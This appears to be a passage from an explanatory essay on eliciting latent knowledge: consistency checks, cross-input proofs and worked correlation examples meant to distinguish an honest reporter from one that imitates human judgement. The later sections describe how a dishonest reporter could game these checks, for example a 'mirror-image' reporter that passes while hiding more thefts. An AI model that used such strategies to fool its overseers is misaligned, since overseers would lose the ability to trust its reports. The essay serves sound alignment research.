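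Loosening the beliefs also protects the honest reporter, but it makes the check less able to reject the human simulator. If the owners require only that hidden thefts make up between 0% and 50% of the cases, the direct translator passes with its count of 30,000, and so does the human simulator with its count of 100. If the range is wide enough, every reporter passes. The owners also have to decide which plans to average over, because a belief can hold for ordinary plans and fail badly for the ones a planner selects. The belief that objects stay put should hold up better for selected plans than the belief that tampering is rare.

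Christiano and colleagues leave most of this open. They would like the penalty for the direct translator (the honest reporter) to be as low as possible, but they think human errors make this difficult, and they have "very little idea" whether that rules out consistency-based methods altogether. They also suspect that consistency shouldn't be about probabilities. They put the question off because they think another problem is harder. Even with a simple check that the honest reporter passes exactly, they would not know how to build a training method that reliably finds that reporter.

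### Two meanings of one question

Consistency checks may also have to distinguish between possible meanings of a question. A commenter on the report imagined one world where people use "Is there a diamond in the room?" to ask about the actual diamond, and another where they use it to ask whether they believe it is there. Nobody in either world knows how to set up a situation where the two readings would have different answers, so the labelled examples are identical. But each world's predictor is also trained on that world's science fiction, which describes such situations and uses the words in that world's sense. The commenter asked whether a successful method has to give the right kind of answer in each world. If so, something in the loss other than the labels has to differ between the worlds.

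The commenter also offered a compromise, a reporter that answers "yes" only when the answer is "yes" on both readings. If people are asking about the actual diamond, this reporter would sometimes raise a false alarm but would never give false reassurance, which would be good enough for guarding a vault. But to combine the two readings, the reporter would need the true answer about the actual diamond, and getting that answer is the original problem.

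Christiano replied that he does want different answers in the two worlds, and that consistency checks are one way to get them. People who cannot stage a situation where belief and fact differ can still discuss one and say how the answer should relate to other facts, and they will say different things in the two worlds. If the question is about the actual diamond, they will insist that the answer is "no" whenever the robber has carried the only diamond out of the building, but if it is about belief, they will accept "yes" in that case as long as the person asking was fooled. A penalty based on these judgements would push the reporter in different directions in the two worlds, even though the labels are the same.

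He mentioned two other ways. The owners could ask many other questions whose meanings also differ between the worlds, in the hope that the simplest way to answer all of those also works for the question about the diamond. Or AI assistants could help people understand so much that their beliefs always match the facts, though he was not optimistic about that.

The reply works well against a reporter that has misread one question. If it answers truthfully about the robber's bag but treats the diamond question as asking what the viewer believes, the two answers will contradict each other as soon as someone is fooled. The human simulator is harder to catch because it treats every question this way. When the camera fools the viewer, it says that the diamond is in the room and that the robber's bag is empty, and those answers are as consistent with each other as the true ones would be. A check then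 has to use questions about the viewer's own mistakes, such as how often a convincing video is fake, and for those questions the owners again have to rely on their own estimates.

### Questioning witnesses separately

To pass a cross-input check, a bad reporter may have to consider many other inputs before it answers, and Christiano and colleagues hope that this will require more computation than answering honestly. They compare this to an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover that tries to convince it of a claim, whether or not the claim is true. If there are two provers that cannot talk to each other, the verifier can cross-check their answers, much as a detective questions two witnesses in separate rooms.

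Map colouring shows why separating the provers helps. Suppose the provers falsely claim that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The verifier picks two neighbouring countries at random and asks for their colours. A single prover who hears both questions can name two different colours every time. Separated provers each hear about only one country. The verifier sometimes asks both about the same country, and their answers have to match, so they do best to agree on a complete colouring beforehand. But any colouring they agree on gives some pair of neighbours the same colour, and a verifier who keeps choosing at random will eventually ask about that pair.

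With one prover, the verifier can check exactly the claims in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Christiano and colleagues explain that a lone prover can work out the most convincing thing to say within that much memory, so the verifier cannot check claims that need more. With several separated provers, the verifier can check everything in NEXP, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger, where even a written-out proof may be exponentially long. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall, 2026) traces this result to work by Babai, Fortnow and Lund in 1990, and notes that the provers may agree on any strategy before the questions begin.

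In the vault, the separate witnesses are runs of the same reporter on different plans. If training picks the plans at random, the reporter has no information about which other plans the human will compare its answer with, so a false story would have to fit all of the exponentially many possibilities. The direct translator only has to translate what the predictor computed for the current plan, so honesty might take the least computation. Elsewhere, Christiano called a direct version of the idea, in which two models that cannot interact must agree on a story, "pretty unlikely to work", but he saw more promise in combining something like it with other methods.

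The separation between runs might also fail. Another commenter suggested that a very capable reporter could leave hints in its surroundings for the other runs to find. Christiano agreed that in the worst case this would defeat every proposal in the report, though he chose to work on other difficulties first. Asadi and colleagues' results suggest that a small leak would not necessarily defeat the check. They show that two provers can exchange any polynomial number of bits without reducing what the verifier can check, as long as the verifier's questions are long enough. The verifier plays many copies of the same game at once, and a short message cannot carry enough information to win them all. But if the provers can share their entire questions, they are in effect a single prover.

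A bigger difference between the theorem and the vault is that the map's verifier knows exactly which answers conflict, while the vault's owners have only their fallible beliefs about diamonds and cameras. The map test also shows only that some valid colouring exists. If a map has several valid colourings, the provers can agree on any of them, even one that looks nothing like the printed map, and pass every round.

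## A numerical example: answers that expose a reporter imitating human judgement

In an appendix, under the heading "strange correlations", Christiano and colleagues work through a case in which the owners badly underestimate how often one kind of plan produces a reassuring camera picture. This error creates a pattern in the human simulator's answers that does not appear in the direct translator's.

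### A harmless-looking property

A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Over a large collection of plans, the vault stops the robber 1% of the time. Another 1% of the time, it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe in about 2% of cases. Christiano and colleagues admit that 1% is unrealistically high for random actions, but say this doesn't affect the example.

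Some of these plans share a property, X, that looks innocuous. For example, the plan might repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. In some real memory chips this corrupts neighbouring locations, a fault called Rowhammer, and here it is the first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor models this mechanism and assigns tampering a probability of 49% when a plan has X. The owners can notice X, perhaps after a lot of work, but they don't see why it matters and still put tampering at 1%. The predictor and the owners both assign a 1% probability to the vault really stopping the robber, and both treat this as independent of tampering.

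The diamond looks safe unless both tampering and defence fail to happen. For plans with X, the predictor's probability of this is

$$P_{\text{pred}}(\text{looks safe}\mid X)=1-0.51\times 0.99=0.4951$$

and the owners' probability is

$$P_{\text{hum}}(\text{looks safe}\mid X)=1-0.99\times 0.99=0.0199$$

or 49.5% against 2%. The owners can discover this mistake without visiting the vault, because they can watch the predicted videos. In 10,000 plans with X they expect to see the diamond about 200 times, and they will see it about 4,950 times. X must somehow help the vault to fake the picture or to protect the diamond, but the videos look the same either way. To find out which it is, the owners have to ask the reporter.

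### Explaining away

The human simulator answers with human inference, and the pattern in its answers comes from a feature of that inference called explaining away. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, illustrate it with a university that admits students either for their ability or because their parents donated money. In the population at large, ability and parental wealth are unrelated. Among the university's students, though, learning that someone has wealthy parents is a reason to lower one's estimate of their ability, because the money may account for their admission. In general, if $A$ and $B$ are two possible causes of an effect, explaining away means that

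$$P(B\mid \text{effect}) > P(B\mid \text{effect}, A)$$

This requires the causes to be substitutes. If an effect needs $A$ and $B$ together, finding $A$ can make $B$ more likely.

How far the probability of $B$ falls depends on how completely $A$ accounts for the effect. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* that if $A$ guarantees the effect, the probability of $B$ returns to what it was before anyone knew the effect had occurred.

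In the vault, tampering guarantees a good picture, and so does a successful defence. An owner who sees the diamond on the screen, and knows only that the plan has X, gives tampering and a successful defence the same probability, 0.01/0.0199, or just over 50%. If the owner then learns that there was tampering, the probability of a successful defence falls back to 1%. If the owner learns instead that there was no tampering, the defence must have worked, since nothing else could have produced the picture. Before learning either, the owner puts the probability that both happened at only 0.0001/0.0199, or 0.5%.

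### The two sets of answers

Suppose the human simulator picks its account of each video at random, using these human probabilities. The Alignment Research Center described how a reporter could do this with little computation, by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed. The answers then vary with the predictor's state even though the reporter never decodes what that state represents.

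When the video shows an empty pedestal, the human simulator reports neither tampering nor a successful defence. When it shows the diamond, which happens in 49.51% of the plans with X, the simulator samples from the owner's beliefs. Over all the plans with X, it therefore reports:

- tampering in 0.4951 × 0.5025, or about 25% of cases;
- a successful defence in another 0.4951 × 0.5025, also about 25%;
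- both together in 0.4951 × 0.005025, or about 0.25%.

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for the last of these, which is the owner's probability of both events given that the diamond looks safe. They left out the final multiplication by the share of videos in which it looks safe. The slip doesn't affect their argument. If the simulator's reports of tampering and defence were independent, they would coincide in 6.2% of cases (0.249 × 0.249), far more than either 0.25% or 0.5%.

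The direct translator reports what happened in each case according to the predictor. It reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1%, and both in 0.49%, which is exactly the product of the first two rates.

Christiano and colleagues give these probabilities but do not calculate a correlation. The correlation coefficients from here on, the formula for them, and the estimates of how many cases a checker needs are this text's own calculations, as is the corrected 0.25%. For two yes-or-no answers, the correlation is

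$$\rho=\frac{p_{\text{both}}-p_T\,p_D}{\sqrt{p_T(1-p_T)\,p_D(1-p_D)}}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_D$ are the frequencies of reported tampering and reported defence. It is 0 when the answers are independent and −1 when each is "yes" exactly when the other is "no".

| Answer, per 10,000 plans with X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering only | 4,851 | 2,463 |
| Successful defence only | 51 | 2,463 |
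| Both | 49 | 25 |
| Neither, and the diamond is visibly gone | 5,049 | 5,049 |
| Correlation between tampering and defence | 0 | −0.32 |

A reporter that stated probabilities for the four combinations, instead of picking one, would produce the same averages. But a simulator that explained every good picture by a successful defence would always give the same answer, so there would be no correlation to measure. The owners would have to catch it by counting its answers, as in the example of the 90,000 plans.

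### How the owners' mistake becomes a correlation

The owners expect tampering in 1% of cases, successful defence in 1%, and both in 0.01%. If the diamond looked safe as often as they expect, the human simulator's answers about tampering and defence would be uncorrelated. But the diamond looks safe about 25 times as often, and the simulator attributes every such video to tampering, defence, or both, so it reports each of these 25 times as often. Reports of tampering and of defence each rise to 25%, and reports of both rise to 0.25%. For the answers to stay independent, reports of both would have to rise by a factor of 25 × 25, to 6.25%.

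The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let $a$ and $b$ be the owners' probabilities of tampering and of a successful defence given X, and let $r$ be the ratio of the predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe to the owners' probability. The human simulator reports tampering with frequency $ra$, defence with frequency $rb$, and both with frequency $rab$, so

$$\rho_{\text{sim}}=-(r-1)\sqrt{\frac{ab}{(1-ra)(1-rb)}}$$

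With $a=b=0.01$ and $r=24.9$, this gives −0.32. When the owners are right about how often the diamond looks safe, $r=1$ and the correlation vanishes.

The checker has to include the plans in which the diamond visibly disappears. If it includes only plans whose videos show the diamond, the direct translator's answers are also strongly correlated, at −0.71, because a good picture without tampering can only mean that the defence worked. This is the same selection effect that links ability to wealth among the university's students. Adding the 5,049 cases with neither tampering nor a successful defence cancels the direct translator's correlation exactly. Cancelling the human simulator's correlation would require about 244,000 such cases.

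### Choosing which sign to penalize

The general penalty procedure can treat the check as a single question with 16 possible answers, one for each combination of four yes-or-no facts: whether the plan has X, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. The checker can use the distribution over these answers to calculate the correlation between tampering and safety. It can also calculate how often the diamond looks safe given X and compare that with what the owners expected. If the diamond looks safe more often than they expected, Christiano and colleagues would penalize a negative correlation between tampering and safety.

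If the diamond looks safe less often than the owners expected, the human simulator's correlation is positive and the penalty has to switch sign. Suppose the owners think that, for plans with some other property, tampering and successful defence each happen half the time, independently. They expect the diamond to look safe in 75% of cases, but it does so in only 30% of the predictor's forecasts. The human simulator will report tampering in 20% of cases and a successful defence in 20%, including 10% where it reports both. If the two answers were independent, it would report both in only 4% of cases, so the correlation is about +0.38.

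The human simulator can't easily mislead the checker about which sign to use, because the owners can use the predicted video to verify its answers about whether the diamond looks safe.

A penalty on the overall distance from the owners' beliefs would again favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator. For plans with X, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 1.26 for the human simulator and 1.57 for the direct translator. The correlation check avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to find a 49% rate of tampering believable.

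The direct translator's correlation is zero only because the example assumes that the true events are independent. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these events may not be independent, since the vault might have the resources to defend the diamond or to tamper with the sensors, but not both. In that case the direct translator never reports both, and its correlation is about −0.10. Penalizing negative correlations would then lower its score for answering truthfully. The human simulator's correlation would still be about −0.32, so it would lose more and the penalty would still favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues also claim that the human simulator will always show the larger negative correlation when the diamond looks safe more often than the owners expected, which is true with these numbers but not in general.

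### When tampering seems incredible

The owners in this example think tampering is as likely as a successful defence. This assumption favours the check, because owners who have never seen a camera corrupted this way might think tampering is far less likely. Suppose they put the chance of tampering at 0.01%, and everything else stays the same.

They now expect the diamond to look safe in 1 − 0.9999 × 0.99, or about 1.01%, of plans with X. When it does look safe, they are 99% sure that the defence worked. The human simulator imitates this judgement, so it reports a successful defence in 49% of all plans with X and tampering in 0.49%. It reports both in 0.005%, whereas it would report both in 0.24% if the two answers were independent. The correlation between the answers has weakened from −0.32 to −0.07.

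A weaker correlation takes more cases to detect. When two answers are independent, the correlation measured in $n$ cases typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, its standard error. The checker needs roughly $(2/\rho)^2$ cases for the human simulator's correlation to be two standard errors from zero. This comes to about 40 with the original numbers and about 880 when the owners put tampering at 0.01%.

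| Owners' estimate of tampering given X | Human simulator reports tampering | Human simulator reports a successful defence | Correlation | Cases with X needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 25% | −0.32 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 45% | −0.19 | 110 |
| 0.01% | 0.49% | 49% | −0.07 | 880 |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 49% | −0.02 | 8,600 |

Once the estimate is very small, making it ten times smaller means that the checker needs about ten times as many cases.

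The counts behind these figures show that the test loses power because reports of tampering become rare. In 40 cases with the original numbers, the human simulator reports tampering about ten times and a successful defence about ten times. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide two or three times, and the chance of no coincidence would be about 4%. The simulator will usually produce none, which is suspicious. In 880 cases at the 0.01% estimate, it reports tampering only about four times. If the two kinds of report were unrelated, they would coincide about twice. Finding no coincidence is again suspicious, but the evidence now consists of about four answers, and the standard error is only a rough guide with so few.

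Finding the cases takes more work than the table suggests. Tampering occurs in 1% of all plans and in 49% of the plans with X, so at most about 2% of plans can have X. If the checker draws plans at random, finding 40 cases with X takes at least 2,000 runs of the predictor, and finding 880 takes at least 43,000. The checker can avoid this by deliberately generating plans with X, but only after somebody has thought to test X. Searching through many properties would also turn up some correlations by chance, so two standard errors would no longer be a safe threshold.

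A more basic difficulty is that, in the meantime, the owners have only a faint correlation to tell a human simulator from an honest reporter describing a defence that works. They already know that X makes the diamond look safe far more often than they expected. Because they don't believe the sensors were tampered with, the human simulator reports that X is an excellent defence. An honest reporter would say almost the same if repeatedly accessing that memory location really did stop robbers.

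The claim that the human simulator always shows the larger negative correlation is also false. Suppose again that tampering and defence can each occur in the vault, but never together. The direct translator's correlation is still about −0.10, while the human simulator's is now about −0.07. A penalty on negative correlations would therefore penalize the direct translator more, and collecting more cases would only make that result more certain.

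The check would be stronger if the owners thought tampering was more likely. A human simulator that inherited their higher estimate would report tampering more often, making the negative correlation easier to see.

### People who explain away too little

These figures all assume that the human simulator explains away exactly as probability theory requires. However, Ambuehl and colleagues conclude from the psychological literature that people often explain away, but usually less than they should. In one experiment they describe, by Morris and Larrick, participants read an essay in favour of Fidel Castro, knowing that the writer had either chosen a side freely or been assigned one at random. When they learned that the side had been assigned, they became much less confident that the writer supported Castro. This is a clear case of explaining away, but in other experiments the effect is weak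 or absent.

People may be more likely to notice a change in probability when it is large. Cruz and colleagues told participants about three kinds of mosquito that spread a fictional disease. Participants learned that a person had the disease and had been bitten by an infected mosquito of one kind, and had to say whether this made a bite from another kind more likely, less likely or neither. The correct answer was "less likely", but the 37 participants in the final sample gave it no more often than chance. The correct drop averaged only about four percentage points. Participants did much better when they learned instead that the person had not been bitten by one kind, which should have raised the probability of a bite from the other by about 16 points. In the original vault example, learning of tampering should lower the probability of a successful defence by 49 points, so this result gives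 some reason to expect people to notice the change.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, measured explaining away as the probability people gave one cause when the effect was present and the other cause was absent, minus the probability they gave it when both the effect and the other cause were present. This difference is 0.99 (100% minus 1%) for the ideal owner in the vault, but it was about 0.1 for the 48 undergraduates whose answers Dettki and colleagues analysed.

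A gap that small would reverse the sign of the correlation. Suppose an owner who sees the diamond still puts tampering and a successful defence at about 50% each, but learning whether there was tampering changes the probability of defence by only 0.1. By the same calculation as before, the human simulator now reports both in about 11% of the plans with X. That is more than the 6.2% expected if they were independent, and the correlation is about +0.27. The correlation becomes negative only when the gap exceeds about 0.51. A checker that penalized only negative correlations would pass this human simulator, although its answers are unrelated to what happened in the vault.

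The figure of 0.1 doesn't transfer directly. The undergraduates had no base rates, so their answers weren't necessarily wrong, and Dettki and colleagues think they were allowing for causes nobody had mentioned. An owner who did the same in the vault would think the diamond might look safe without either tampering or a successful defence, a possibility the original example rules out. A human simulator might also reason more carefully than the people it imitates. Most of the more than 20 language models that Dettki and colleagues tested explained away more strongly than the undergraduates, and a reporter built from such a model might bring back the negative correlation. To choose the right sign, the checker needs to know how the human simulator reasons from a picture to its causes, as well as how likely the owners thought the picture was.

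## How a bad reporter can pass the checks, and at what cost

Even a checker that chooses the right sign penalizes only one pattern of answers, and the direct translator is not the only reporter that avoids it. Any reporter that matches the labels and keeps the penalty low will pass training. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect a bad reporter to switch from plain imitation to giving answers that look consistent to whoever is checking. They ask whether a reporter can do this without telling the truth, and whether it is easy.

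The second question matters because training can also penalize computation. If cheating is possible but takes more computation than translating, training can still favor the direct translator.

### Shifting the answers

For the correlation check, Christiano and colleagues sketch a cheating strategy that goes roughly like this:

1. Run the human's inference on the actions and the predicted video, as the human simulator does, to get a probability for each possible account of what happened.
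2. Look for a property of the plan and a pair of facts for which imitating a human would produce a large correlation. Work out whether that correlation would be positive or negative.
3. Change the probabilities so as to push the correlation the other way, but only move probability between accounts that fit the same video. The owners can check the video, so the reporter must never contradict it.
4. Repeat this for other properties and pairs of facts, until the reporter has saved more in penalties than imitating a human was costing it.

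They give no figures for this strategy, so the figures here come from applying it to their robber example. In that example, when a plan has the property X and the video shows the diamond, the human simulator hardly ever reports both tampering and a successful defence, so its answers had a correlation of −0.32.

A cheating reporter can fix this by reporting both more often. The correlation disappears if it reports both in about 17% of these cases and each one alone in about 41.5%. The reporter can do this without finding out what happened in any particular vault.

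Many other mixtures work too. Let $t$ be the rate at which the reporter reports tampering, over all plans with X, and $d$ the rate at which it reports a successful defence. The diamond visibly disappears in 50.49% of these plans, and in those the reporter has to say that neither happened. The two answers are then independent whenever

$$(1-t)(1-d)=0.5049$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. The true rates, $t=0.49$ and $d=0.01$, satisfy it, but so do $t=0.01$ and $d=0.49$.

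### The mirror image of the truth

Suppose that whenever a plan has X and the video shows the diamond, the reporter picks one of three accounts at random. It reports a working defence and no sensor tampering 98% of the time, both a working defence and tampering 1% of the time, and only tampering 1% of the time. The table compares rounded counts for this mirror-image reporter, the direct translator, and the cheating reporter that says "both" more often.

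| Answer, per 10,000 plans with X | Direct translator | Simulator that says "both" more often | Mirror-image reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering only | 4,851 | 2,057 | 50 |
| Successful defence only | 51 | 2,057 | 4,852 |
| Both | 49 | 838 | 50 |
| Neither, and the diamond is visibly gone | 5,049 | 5,049 | 5,049 |
| Correlation between tampering and defence | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The mirror-image reporter reports tampering in 1% of cases and a successful defence in 49%, when the true rates are 49% and 1%. Its correlation is about 0.002, and a checker would need around a million cases to distinguish that from zero.

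The mirror-image reporter is also worse than the human simulator, which the penalty was meant to remove. In 4,851 of the 10,000 plans, the diamond is gone and the video hides the theft. The human simulator reports the diamond safe in about 2,440 of these plans, and the mirror-image reporter does so in about 4,800. Penalizing the correlation could therefore lead training to produce a reporter that conceals nearly twice as many thefts.

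This does not hurt the reporter's performance on the labelled examples, because the human's inference there already puts nearly all the probability on one account, leaving almost none to move.

As before, the predictor's internal state can serve as the random seed. The Alignment Research Center noted that if the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, a simulator that randomizes this way will also be simpler and faster than the translator.

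### Looking more consistent than an honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues point out that a cheating reporter can also appear more consistent than the direct translator, by adding correlations in the opposite direction from the one the checker associates with human imitation. A reporter that answered "both" every time the video showed the diamond would be absurd, but its correlation would be +1, so it would get the best score if the penalty kept falling as the correlation rose.

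A checker can prevent that by penalizing only correlations below zero. But in the earlier case where the vault never manages both, this checker still penalizes the direct translator for its accurate correlation of −0.10, and doesn't penalize the mirror-image reporter.

The owners' beliefs can't be used to choose between the direct translator and the mirror-image reporter, because both differ from those beliefs by the same amount, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 1.57. The direct translator contradicts the owners about tampering, and the mirror-image reporter contradicts them about defence.

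If the owners thought tampering much less likely than a successful defence, the comparison would favour the mirror-image reporter. If they put the probability of tampering at 0.01%, for example, the divergence would be about 3.8 for the direct translator and 1.6 for the mirror-image reporter. The mirror-image reporter's false account becomes more believable as the owners' estimate of tampering falls.

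### What might give it away

The mirror-image reporter reports that X stops robbers, so the owners could ask which robbers it stops. Suppose half the robbers are clumsy and half are skilled, and the vault really stops 1.9% of the clumsy ones and 0.1% of the skilled ones. A faked picture hides thefts by both kinds equally well, so with X the diamond looks safe in about 50% of the plans with clumsy robbers and 49% of those with skilled ones. The mirror-image reporter will report that the vault stopped 49.5% of the clumsy robbers and 48.6% of the skilled ones. Owners who know even a little about burglary will find it strange that skill makes so little difference.

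The reporter could respond by crediting the defence less often when the robber is skilled, which applies the fourth step of the cheating strategy to another property. But it would still have to explain all the pictures of a safe diamond, so it would have to report more tampering. In this case, the extra check moves its answers closer to the truth.

As another check, the owners could ask about a plan, then run the predictor further ahead to see whether the video ever reveals a theft, for instance because the fake picture in front of the camera tears. The direct translator's early reports of tampering would predict such discoveries, unlike randomly chosen reports. The owners could also keep the first steps of a plan with X and change the ending. If the same steps can then make the camera show something obviously false, X has something to do with the camera.

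The Alignment Research Center's contest rules prevented entrants from relying on either of these checks. Entrants had to assume that some tampering is never discovered, whatever anyone does afterwards, and that its early steps are of no use for tampering that people could detect. Real tampering may not fit these assumptions, which favor the cheating reporter, so the checks would be worth running in practice. But they can't be the basis of a method that works in the worst case.

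Comparing a reporter's accounts of nearly identical plans helps less than one might expect. If the human simulator draws its answers at random, it will give different accounts of two such plans about half the time, but the mirror-image reporter will do so only about 4% of the time.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy always exists. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training on behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent. The remaining hope is that cheating takes too much computation.

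### Why honesty can cost more than imitation

A reporter requires information to specify it and computation to produce each answer. The amount of information is the reporter's complexity, which in a neural network depends on its parameters.

The human simulator requires the human's model of the world, a method of inference, and a way to read the video out of the predictor. The first two don't change even if the predictor becomes a thousand times larger. The direct translator requires a function for each human concept. With a small predictor, these functions may well be simpler than a whole model of how a person thinks, but they can become more complicated as the predictor grows, with no obvious limit.

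Suppose the owners want to know how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the translation is easy. It gets harder if the predictor represents the room as molecules, then atoms, then fields, because each layer adds another step between the predictor's variables and a person. Christiano and colleagues concede that the number of layers is limited, since the physical world has finite complexity. They think other kinds of mismatch could also make translation harder, and that it may already be quite complex for existing neural networks.

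Their Game of Life example makes the comparison more exact. The predictor tracks every cell, while the humans see only block counts and recognize a handful of objects by size and movement. One kind of object, for example, has size 13, moves in a straight line at speed 2, and comes out of an "active" region on 0.1% of steps.

The human simulator needs only this list of objects and habits, whereas the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells behind each object and has to compare that pattern with the grid, cell by cell, to find the object.

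Suppose the objects consist of more and more cells, and the humans' view becomes coarser to match. A pattern of a million cells takes a million entries to write down and a million comparisons to recognize, but the humans' description of how the object behaves may still fit on one line. Christiano and colleagues argue that the direct translator's complexity and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the simulator's grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the direct translator could then be more complex and slower than the simulator.

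This shows that honesty can take more computing resources than dishonesty, but not that it usually does. If a large pattern is repetitive, a short program can generate it, so the translator doesn't have to store every cell. The translator also doesn't always have to look at every cell.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier attempt at the problem that came out of a week's work with Christiano, has a good test case for this. The humans see one number summarizing each square of $10^7$ by $10^7$ cells. They divide the world into gliders, "still life", which never changes, and "soup", which changes unpredictably. An adversary builds a soup that regulates its own cell count, so that the humans see a steady number and mistake it for still life. It can then pass through walls that they believe are solid.

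The human simulator answers "still life" based on the steady number. The direct translator has to look for changing cells. If 1% of cells are changing, a random sample of a few hundred will almost certainly include one, so an honest answer takes very little computation. If the adversary needs only a thousand changing cells, each cell in the sample has a chance of one in $10^{11}$ of being among them. Unless the predictor keeps track of where the machine is, the translator may have to search nearly the whole square. The computation needed for an honest answer therefore depends on how the predictor organizes its information, as well as on how much information it has.

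### Reusing the predictor's work

The direct translator has an advantage that could grow with the predictor. It can reuse the inference the predictor has already done, which is often hard, while the human simulator has to do inference from scratch in the human's net. If the questions are hard enough, a simulator that tries to answer them well may need more computation than the translator.

This affects training, though, only if the translator gets something right that the simulator gets wrong, or gets it right with less computation. Decrypting a message is an extremely hard inference problem, but neither of them could solve it. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether anyone could build a training set with enough hard problems on which the translator does better. They consider this approach more promising than their other ways of penalizing a reporter for its complexity or computation.

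Another way to use the predictor's work is to penalize the reporter for everything the predictor had to compute before the reporter could answer. Suppose the predictor works forwards in time, and a robber covers the camera with a fake screen and takes the diamond. Much later, the screen rips. The direct translator can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, because the rip changes what a human would believe.

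This advantage reverses when the robber is more careful, which is the case that matters most to the owners. This robber first makes sure that the camera will always show a safe diamond, and takes the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, it is clear what the human will believe, but not yet whether the robber will take the diamond. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show that the diamond is safe *or* that the human will think so can already answer "safe". The direct translator is slower because it still has to determine whether the diamond is safe.

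Training might even be unable to find an honest reporter, whatever the penalties. Christiano's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number $n$, you pick a smaller number $a$ and check whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes and almost every other number fails, but a few composite numbers pass for every choice of $a$. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

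Somebody who knew only Fermat's test could predict its results perfectly and still be unable to tell 561 from a prime. Better tests exist, but people used Fermat's for a long time before they found them. Similarly, a predictor might correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond, and there might be no practical way to learn from its internals whether the diamond is real. In that case, a loss that rewards honesty would not help, because gradient descent could not find the honest reporter.

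Christiano calls this an extremely weird situation and says that in some sense the predictor doesn't know about the tampering. He had found no example of two clearly different mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart. Even so, he put only about a 20% chance on some general principle being both true and strong enough to rule out the problem.

### The step that needs the predictor

The cheating strategy takes more computation than imitating a human because it also searches for suspicious correlations and moves probability between accounts. Nearly all of this extra computation happens inside the human's model, and that part does not grow with the size of the predictor.

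The exception is finding out which way the owners are wrong. To know that imitation will produce a negative correlation for plans with X, the reporter has to know that the diamond looks safe more often under those plans than the owners expect. Whether it does depends on the predictor, and the obvious way to find out is to run the predictor on several plans with X.

In the robber example, ten runs would usually be enough. The chance that at least two of the ten videos show the diamond is about 99% at the predictor's rate of 49.5%, and less than 2% at the owners' rate of 2%. But ten runs are a lot for one property, and the strategy may need to cover many properties. The direct translator needs only the run that produced the video in front of it, so it could easily take less computation than a cheating reporter that had to compute all the others.

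Christiano and colleagues get around this with an intermediate model that is somewhat better than the human's and far smaller than the predictor. Where it disagrees with the human's model about what the camera will show, the human is probably wrong, so the reporter can use the intermediate model to find the direction of the error. In their illustration, the human's net has size $N$, the intermediate model $2N$, and the predictor $10^{12}N$.

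If the compute used by a run is proportional to the size of the model, a thousand runs of the intermediate model use $2{,}000N$. Under the contest's terms, a human variable can also depend on a constant fraction of the predictor's net. If that fraction is 1%, translating a single answer uses about $10^{10}N$, which is five million times as much. For the robber, the intermediate model might include the fact that repeatedly accessing one place in memory can corrupt its neighbours, but nothing about the physics of the chip.

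But the intermediate model can reveal only the human errors that it doesn't also make. During training, the checker can run the full predictor many times for each property. It could look for properties where the predictor's videos differ from what both the owners and any model of modest size would predict. The cheating reporter could not determine which way to shift its answers on those properties, and the direct translator would not need to. The cheating reporter could keep up by using a larger intermediate model, but the compute it needs would rise towards the predictor's. How far depends on how many of the owners' errors a small model can find, which Christiano and colleagues do not estimate.

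The reporter may also have options that need less computation. It could memorize the direction of the owners' error for properties that come up often in training, which takes parameters instead of computation. Or it could avoid reporting tampering. In the earlier example where the human simulator's correlation was +0.38, a reporter that used the mirror image's 98–1–1 mixture, without information about which way the owners were wrong, would have a correlation of only about +0.03. Such rare reports of tampering cannot correlate strongly with much. The checker would have to ask other questions, such as which robbers the supposed defence stops.

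### How much weight the cost argument bears

Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight". They say it is quite possible that some consistency check gives direct translation a large computational advantage. They also describe the cheating strategy as a rough sketch, and say that to reject a particular method they would want to write out its checks and the cheating algorithm precisely, and confirm that the algorithm gets a low loss. One coherent world where cheating takes little computation would be enough for a counterexample, but until somebody fills in the details, it isn't certain that the sketch describes such a world.

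The contest's terms also allowed for this possibility. The Alignment Research Center suspected that any solution would have to examine the model's structure as well as its behaviour. It thought the most plausible exception was a way to reliably make the loss computationally hard to game, and it mentioned consistency checks as one possible way to do this.

The checks might help even if honesty isn't the easiest way to pass them. Suppose the easiest way is to work out what really happened for some questions and use tricks for the rest. That reporter would still lie, but it would contain a working translation from the predictor's terms into human ones. Christiano and colleagues think that getting training to produce such a translation at all may be the hardest part of the problem. The mirror-image reporter is discouraging because it passes the correlation check without containing any translation.

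Christiano's current research also depends on how hard it is to understand a model. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he described ARC's bet that explaining an interesting computational phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and gave the bet less than even odds. If the bet is right, understanding a predictor might take roughly as many resources as training one. Honest answers would then be feasible for a developer determined to get them, but a human simulator could still require far fewer resources.

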